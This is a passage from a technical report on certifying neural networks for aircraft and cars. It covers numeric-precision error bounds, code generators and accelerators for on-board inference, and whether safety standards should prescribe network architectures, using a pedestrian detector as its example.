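| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
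| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Two of the load estimator's failures have a listed difference below the tolerance. The paper does not explain this, but the figures may have been rounded down.

The tolerance of 0.008 also looks too generous. The paper's formula limits the growth in mean squared error to ε² + 2ε|*b*|, where *b* is the trained model's average error after positive and negative errors cancel. This limit holds if every output shifts by the same amount, but it can fail if outputs shift in different directions. For example, if two estimates are wrong by +0.1 and −0.1, *b* is zero, and with ε = 0.01 the formula limits the growth to 0.0001. If the installed model's errors are +0.11 and −0.11, the mean squared error grows by 0.0021.

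Replacing |*b*| with the mean absolute error gives a bound that always holds. With the paper's own figures, this cuts the weight estimator's tolerance from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point becomes borderline. Rounding errors are unlikely to line up with a model's existing errors in this way, but the method is supposed to guarantee the result even if they do. The differences are also only the largest found on the test samples, though the paper suggests that later work might prove a limit for all inputs.

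### Exact reproduction on a helicopter computer

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, apply a stricter criterion that removes the need for a budget. The installed model must give the same output as the trained one, down to the last bit. Their network estimates a helicopter's total weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements over 25 time steps. Helicopters have no on-board sensor for total weight, so crews rely on a cautious sum of the empty weight, fuel and load. Valot and colleagues assume that the safety assessment would assign the network DAL C.

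The engineers tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. Eight reproduced the trained model's outputs exactly on the test data. The ninth failed because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions, and it passed once the engineers switched on the compiler's strict arithmetic option. A small network on an ordinary processor can therefore reproduce the trained model exactly, and when it does, the trained model's test results also hold for the installed network on the same inputs.

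To make this possible, the engineers had to change the network's activation functions. Like the battery network, it is an LSTM, and the standard LSTM uses the sigmoid function, which requires exponentials that are slow to calculate on the aircraft's computer. The original version also used ReLU, which has no upper limit, so values could overflow. They replaced both with a "clamp" that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. This changes what the network computes, so they allow for further training if accuracy drops. They then used interval-bound propagation to show that no intermediate result exceeds the range of its number format.

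The engineers treat the weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's category for data files, so they can retrain the network without revising the code. A checksum detects corrupted weights when the computer starts. The total size of the weights must stay below its value before training for the overflow analysis to remain valid.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel avoided this category because of the verification it requires. Valot and colleagues try to provide that verification through statistical tests. The average error was 1.9 per cent of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 per cent, and they calculated a confidence interval around it. An authority would have to accept these tests as verification of the weights, and Valot and colleagues describe their work only as a good starting point for certification.

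### ACETONE: C code with a time limit

ACETONE, developed by researchers in Toulouse, generates C code from a trained network. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, explain that the code runs the layers in a fixed order and stores their results in memory reserved in advance. Engineers can therefore calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the program can take. They need this limit because a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one, and a flight computer gives each task a fixed time slot.

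The tool accepts fully connected and convolutional networks but has no LSTM operator. Neither does onnx2c, the other open-source generator in the 2025 tests, so the helicopter team had to draw the LSTM by hand in Scade, a commercial modelling tool. The developers can qualify Scade's code generator under aviation rules, and they rely on this to skip low-level tests of the generated code.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to processors with several cores, which can work on different layers at once. Their example is based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with some parallel branches of layers. On one core, the calculated limit on running time was 29 billion cycles, or 29 seconds at a billion cycles per second. Four cores reduced it by only 8 per cent, because two early convolutions, which this scheme cannot split between cores, account for 83 per cent of the total. In the part of the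 network with parallel branches, the limit fell by 46 per cent. They leave it to the user to redesign a network with more branches, which gives developers a reason other than accuracy to choose one architecture over another.

### VTA: an accelerator that engineers can inspect

The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open design for a chip that multiplies matrices. Much faster chips exist for neural networks, but certification requires engineers to know how a chip works. Engineers can load the VTA onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture, and aircraft makers already use FPGAs. The VTA originally depended on TVM, a compiler that transforms a network in so many steps that its output is hard to trace back to the original network. The TVM project has since dropped the VTA.

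In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) present a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection. They used it to run LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, in two simulators, and the output matched the expected result bit for bit. The calculation took 6,358 cycles, or 9.8 microseconds at an assumed 650 MHz, excluding the loading and storing of data. They have not yet run the network on a physical chip, and they still link the layers by hand.

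The VTA uses 8-bit integers for inputs, weights and outputs. Both networks in the 2025 tests failed at 12 bits, so they would probably need retraining for 8-bit arithmetic before they could run on such a chip.

### A safer subset of ONNX

The Safe ONNX (SONNX) group is writing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among its members. The group describes each operator in plain language and mathematics, with limits on the permitted inputs and settings. It then writes a formal specification and a low-level version, proves that the low-level version agrees with the specification, and extracts C code from the low-level version. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers operators including addition, convolution, matrix multiplication and sigmoid. Its example of a complete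 network is logistic regression, one of the simplest trained models.

Valot and colleagues see two drawbacks: few machine-learning developers use the format, and fixing each operator's algorithm rules out optimisations for particular hardware. Critical Software suggests that developers test faster versions against the verified code. That would allow the optimisations, but a faster version may round differently, so the developers would again need a tolerance.

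None of these tools is compulsory, but a team that depends on one has to design its network to fit:

| Tool | What it supports | What it excludes or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | Fully connected and convolutional networks, including branches | Recurrent networks such as LSTMs |
| VTA compiler | Matrix multiplication and element-wise steps such as ReLU, in 8-bit integers | Automatic links between layers |
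| SONNX verified operators | A small set, including convolution and sigmoid | Most of ONNX's 180 or more operators |

A team that chose ACETONE could not use a transformer for its pedestrian detector, however well it performed, without extending the tool.

### Multicore chips and graphics processors

DO-178C covers the C code from ACETONE or Scade much as it does any other airborne program. For the VTA, it would cover the software that prepares and starts the calculation, while DO-254, the equivalent standard for electronic hardware, would cover the circuit. Both standards work best when engineers can inspect the design and predict its timing.

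Multicore chips make timing harder to predict because the cores share memory and can delay one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin for this interference instead of analysing it precisely. When they ran their network on a four-core chip, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine of ten runs and much longer in the other. Their timing tool did not support that chip, so they calculated worst-case limits for a simpler one and could not compare these limits with the measurements.

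Graphics processors have both problems. They divide a sum among many units, which affects the order of the additions, and their makers publish little about how they work internally. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* addresses the first problem by extending NNEF, another exchange format, so that developers can trace how they have split up the work, and demonstrates this in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its graphics processors. Timing remains the larger obstacle. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that the aeronautical sector is "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators" and propose multicore processors as a quicker solution for small and medium-sized networks.

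## Should standards prescribe network architectures?

No car or aircraft standard rules out transformers or any other kind of network by name, though tools such as ACETONE limit a team's choice. Some safety engineers think a standard should list or restrict the designs that developers may use. Others want it to state objectives and require evidence that a design meets them, or to require an assurance argument and leave the design to the developer.

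Suppose an authority has approved a car whose pedestrian detector is a convolutional network, and the manufacturer wants to replace the network with a transformer that misses fewer people. A transformer cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and computes new numbers for each patch from a weighted average over all the patches. It calculates the averaging weights afresh for each image, whereas a convolution applies the same filters to every image. A 224 × 224 photograph has 196 patches, so one averaging step needs 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights.

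### The AI row in IEC 61508

The best-known restriction on AI in a safety standard is in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, from which ISO 26262 derives. IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 (lowest) to 4. Its software tables resemble those in Part 6 of ISO 26262 but include the grade "NR", for "not recommended". Developers who use a technique graded NR have to justify it to the assessor.

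Table A.2, on software architecture, has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and lists the technique as not recommended (NR) at SIL 2 to 4. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) and Milburn and Erskine's paper on autonomous railways (2019) both read this as advice against any AI at SIL 2 or above, but they leave out the words "fault correction".

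Part 7 of the standard, as quoted in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults, using rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification. This sounds like the rule-based programs of the 1980s. The next row, with the same NR grades, covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the standard discourages both because a control system that repairs itself becomes unpredictable. In their view, the AI row doesn't cover AI that performs the control function, because such AI is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. *AI at work* (2021) also reads the AI row as being about error correction.

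The narrow reading fits the text better but does little to help the developer of a pedestrian detector. *Foreseeing the Impact* lists the properties that AI may compromise, including predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. A deep network has trouble achieving these properties regardless of what the row covers. Braband and Schäbe accept that its behaviour can be predicted only statistically, and would count its errors toward the system's allowance for random failures.

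The railway standard EN 50128 had the same row, with NR starting as low as SIL 1. EN 50716 replaced that standard in 2023, and according to BSI the row is now called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The railway committee has therefore written the broad reading into the text. A draft amendment published by EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, would explain that the table does not strictly apply to support tools and would add examples of AI in non-safety-critical areas. It would impose no new requirements.

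The new title is broad. Braband and Schäbe treat machine learning as statistical curve-fitting and use linear regression as their simplest example, so an engineer who fits a straight line to measured braking distances is arguably using machine learning. The row also doesn't help to choose between the two pedestrian detectors, because it discourages both equally if read broadly and applies to neither if read narrowly.

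### Approved designs

Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, argue for prescription by comparing neural networks with the software of several decades ago. Engineers then had few good practices, and standards later required those that had proved effective. For example, the explanatory part of IEC 61508, in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), suggests limiting each subprogram to two to four screens of code. An assessor can check such a rule in minutes and apply it equally to every company. If rules like this do make failures rarer, they also offer some protection against failures too rare for testing to find.

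Adler and colleagues write that a standard needs a known relationship between applying a method and reducing failures. Nobody has established that relationship for neural networks. Adler and colleagues searched for methods that could go into a catalogue, starting from 885 documents and keeping 43. They found ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for dealing with them, but they did not analyse each method in detail, and their list does not establish that relationship.

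Braband and Schäbe suggest a rule about layers. For dependable applications, they would use one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, with enough units. Such a network computes

*F*(*x*) = Σ *v*ᵢ φ(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

where φ is the activation function and the sum runs over *N* units. The universal approximation theorem states that with enough units, *F* can come as close as required to any continuous function. They conclude that such a network can always represent the right answer, if a continuous function can separate the classes, which they concede is hard to justify in general.

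The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that *N* will be practical. For example, a layer of two ReLU units can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half, which gives a graph with two straight pieces. Each further layer of two units doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers (20 units) give 1,024. A single layer of *N* ReLU units gives at most *N* + 1 pieces for one input, so it would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph. The rule would exclude both pedestrian detectors. Braband and Schäbe also require a bounded activation function, which would exclude ReLU, although other versions of the theorem cover it.

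Aravantinos and Diehl considered a catalogue of authorised "primitive" networks, which was meant to stop developers from hiding their trial and error, not to make networks safer. They also considered a default layer size, but worried that such limits might be too restrictive and left the question to later research.

Any list of approved architectures would also age quickly. In 2020, two years after the current edition of ISO 26262 was published, researchers showed that transformers could match convolutional networks on large image-recognition tasks. A list in that edition would not have included transformers, and a manufacturer that wanted to use them would now have to wait for the third edition or ask its assessor for an exception.

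### Stating what a rule is for

Salay and colleagues proposed in 2017 that ISO 26262 should specify techniques by their intent and maturity. For example, the rule against using a variable name twice is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. They would replace that rule with a requirement for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, which a programmer could meet in any programming language.

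This would also make it harder to get credit for a coverage result that reveals little. One run of a network can achieve full structural coverage, so a team can report 100 per cent and move on. If the objective were to find behaviour that no requirement explains, the team would have to admit that the run had not met it. The difficulty is defining "accepted", because developers have many ways to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, and a committee would have to decide which are mature enough to count.

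ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts technology by whether such methods exist. The text is available as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition. It defines three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary safety properties.
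- **Class III:** no known methods achieve those properties.

Each part of a system has its own class. The C++ libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. The report combines the class with a usage level, from A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where the AI is isolated and cannot affect the safety function. At level D, developers can apply existing standards whatever the class. At every other level, the report has no suitable set of requirements for Class III, and it allows learning only during development.

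Replacing the detector could change its class but not its usage level, which would be A1 in a car that brakes by itself. A small ReLU network might be Class II because verifiers can prove useful properties of it, while a large transformer might be Class III until researchers develop comparable methods. This ties the restriction to the lack of such methods, so it can lapse once they exist. But the report does not specify how much evidence Class II requires, so two assessors could classify the same transformer differently.

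In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that courts may treat even an informative report such as TR 5469 as a guide to professional practice. He also objects to the report's description of AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that uses the model to produce, for example, a prediction. He argues that this description does not fit the F-15 that NASA flew with a neural network adjusting the commands to the control surfaces. It fits a pedestrian detector better, since the detector's output is a kind of prediction.

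ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, TS 22440. Unlike a Technical Report, a Technical Specification can contain requirements. It is unclear how close the document is to publication or whether it will specify what evidence is sufficient for Class II.

### Leaving the design to the argument

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, argues that standards can hardly use integrity levels to select safety measures for machine learning. It recommends that developers instead choose measures for each product and argue that they are sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach and does not cover specific AI methods in detail.

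UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly covers neural network problems such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Braband and Schäbe object that the 2019 draft specified what to argue but not how. The draft's preface warned that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

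AMLAS, the York method behind the SMIRK safety case, gives developers more practical guidance. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, which developers fill in with their own evidence. They also log their design decisions, but can choose any kind of network they can justify. Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work, concentrating on the period before release, and calling for evidence that is complex and expensive to produce.

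In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin set out requirements for any standard for certifying neural networks. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes their work as a set of questions and guidelines for a future standard, focused on certifying the training process rather than the network. In the 2000s Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly proposed safety criteria as goals in an assurance argument. These criteria required the network to perform the right function, behave predictably, tolerate faulty inputs and avoid hazardous outputs.

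None of these criteria specifies layers, but the method that Kurd, Kelly and Jim Austin proposed for meeting them severely restricts the design. Engineers insert written rules into a network, train it, and then extract the refined rules for inspection. Putzer and Wozniak note that extracting the rules is NP-hard. The method also needs initial rules, and nobody can write adequate ones for recognising pedestrians, so it would exclude both the convolutional detector and the transformer. Open goals can therefore lead to a narrower choice of networks than a list of approved architectures would allow.

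The main weakness of the approach is that developers write the argument for their own product. Chen and colleagues cite the criticism that Goal Structuring Notation, a popular diagram format for safety cases, shows how an argument fits together but gives limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers sometimes draw the diagram only after making the decisions it documents. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and had misjudged the fire hazard.

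### Replacing the detector

Under all three approaches, the manufacturer can keep its hazard analysis and most of its requirements when it replaces the detector. The approaches differ mainly in how it justifies the new design and who judges it:

| | Approved designs | Stated objectives | Assurance argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use a transformer | Only if the list includes it, or with an exception | No separate permission | No separate permission |
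| New design evidence | A check against the list | Evidence for every objective that the network affects | A review of every claim that relied on the old design |
| Who decides what is enough | The committee, in advance | The authority, objective by objective | The assessor, for the whole argument |

The claims in the last column could be hard to find. For example, a manufacturer might argue in its safety case that a pedestrian's position in the image hardly matters because a convolution uses the same filters everywhere. A standard transformer has much less of this property built in, so a manufacturer that switched to one would have to show by testing that it had learned to handle different positions. If the car also has a second, convolutional detector, the manufacturer would have to measure again how often both detectors miss the same person. That might well happen less often, since the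 two designs now differ more.

The manufacturer must repeat the tests of the trained network whichever approach applies. It would have to repeat most of them even after only retraining the old network, since retraining alone can change a network's structure, as Salay and colleagues warned. Road experience with the old network does not count toward the new one either. Braband and Schäbe put the failure-free operation needed to rely on such experience at 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. At one hour a day, 100,000 cars would need about eight years to reach the higher figure.

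The manufacturer may be able to test the replacement on the same images as the old network. The formula that gave 26,393 images for one network in the taxi example gives about 28,800 for two, an increase of about 9 per cent. But if the manufacturer switches to a transformer because the old detector missed people in those images, the test results have influenced the design, and it needs a new test set.

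Changing a network's architecture adds the most work when other evidence depends on the old architecture. Transformers usually calculate their averaging weights with exponentials, so a team switching to one would have to recheck rounding and running time, and perhaps find another code generator. If the approval relied on a proof from a verifier that handles only ReLU networks, the authority would have good reason to insist on ReLU or a new proof. It would have much less reason to if the manufacturer had never relied on a proof.
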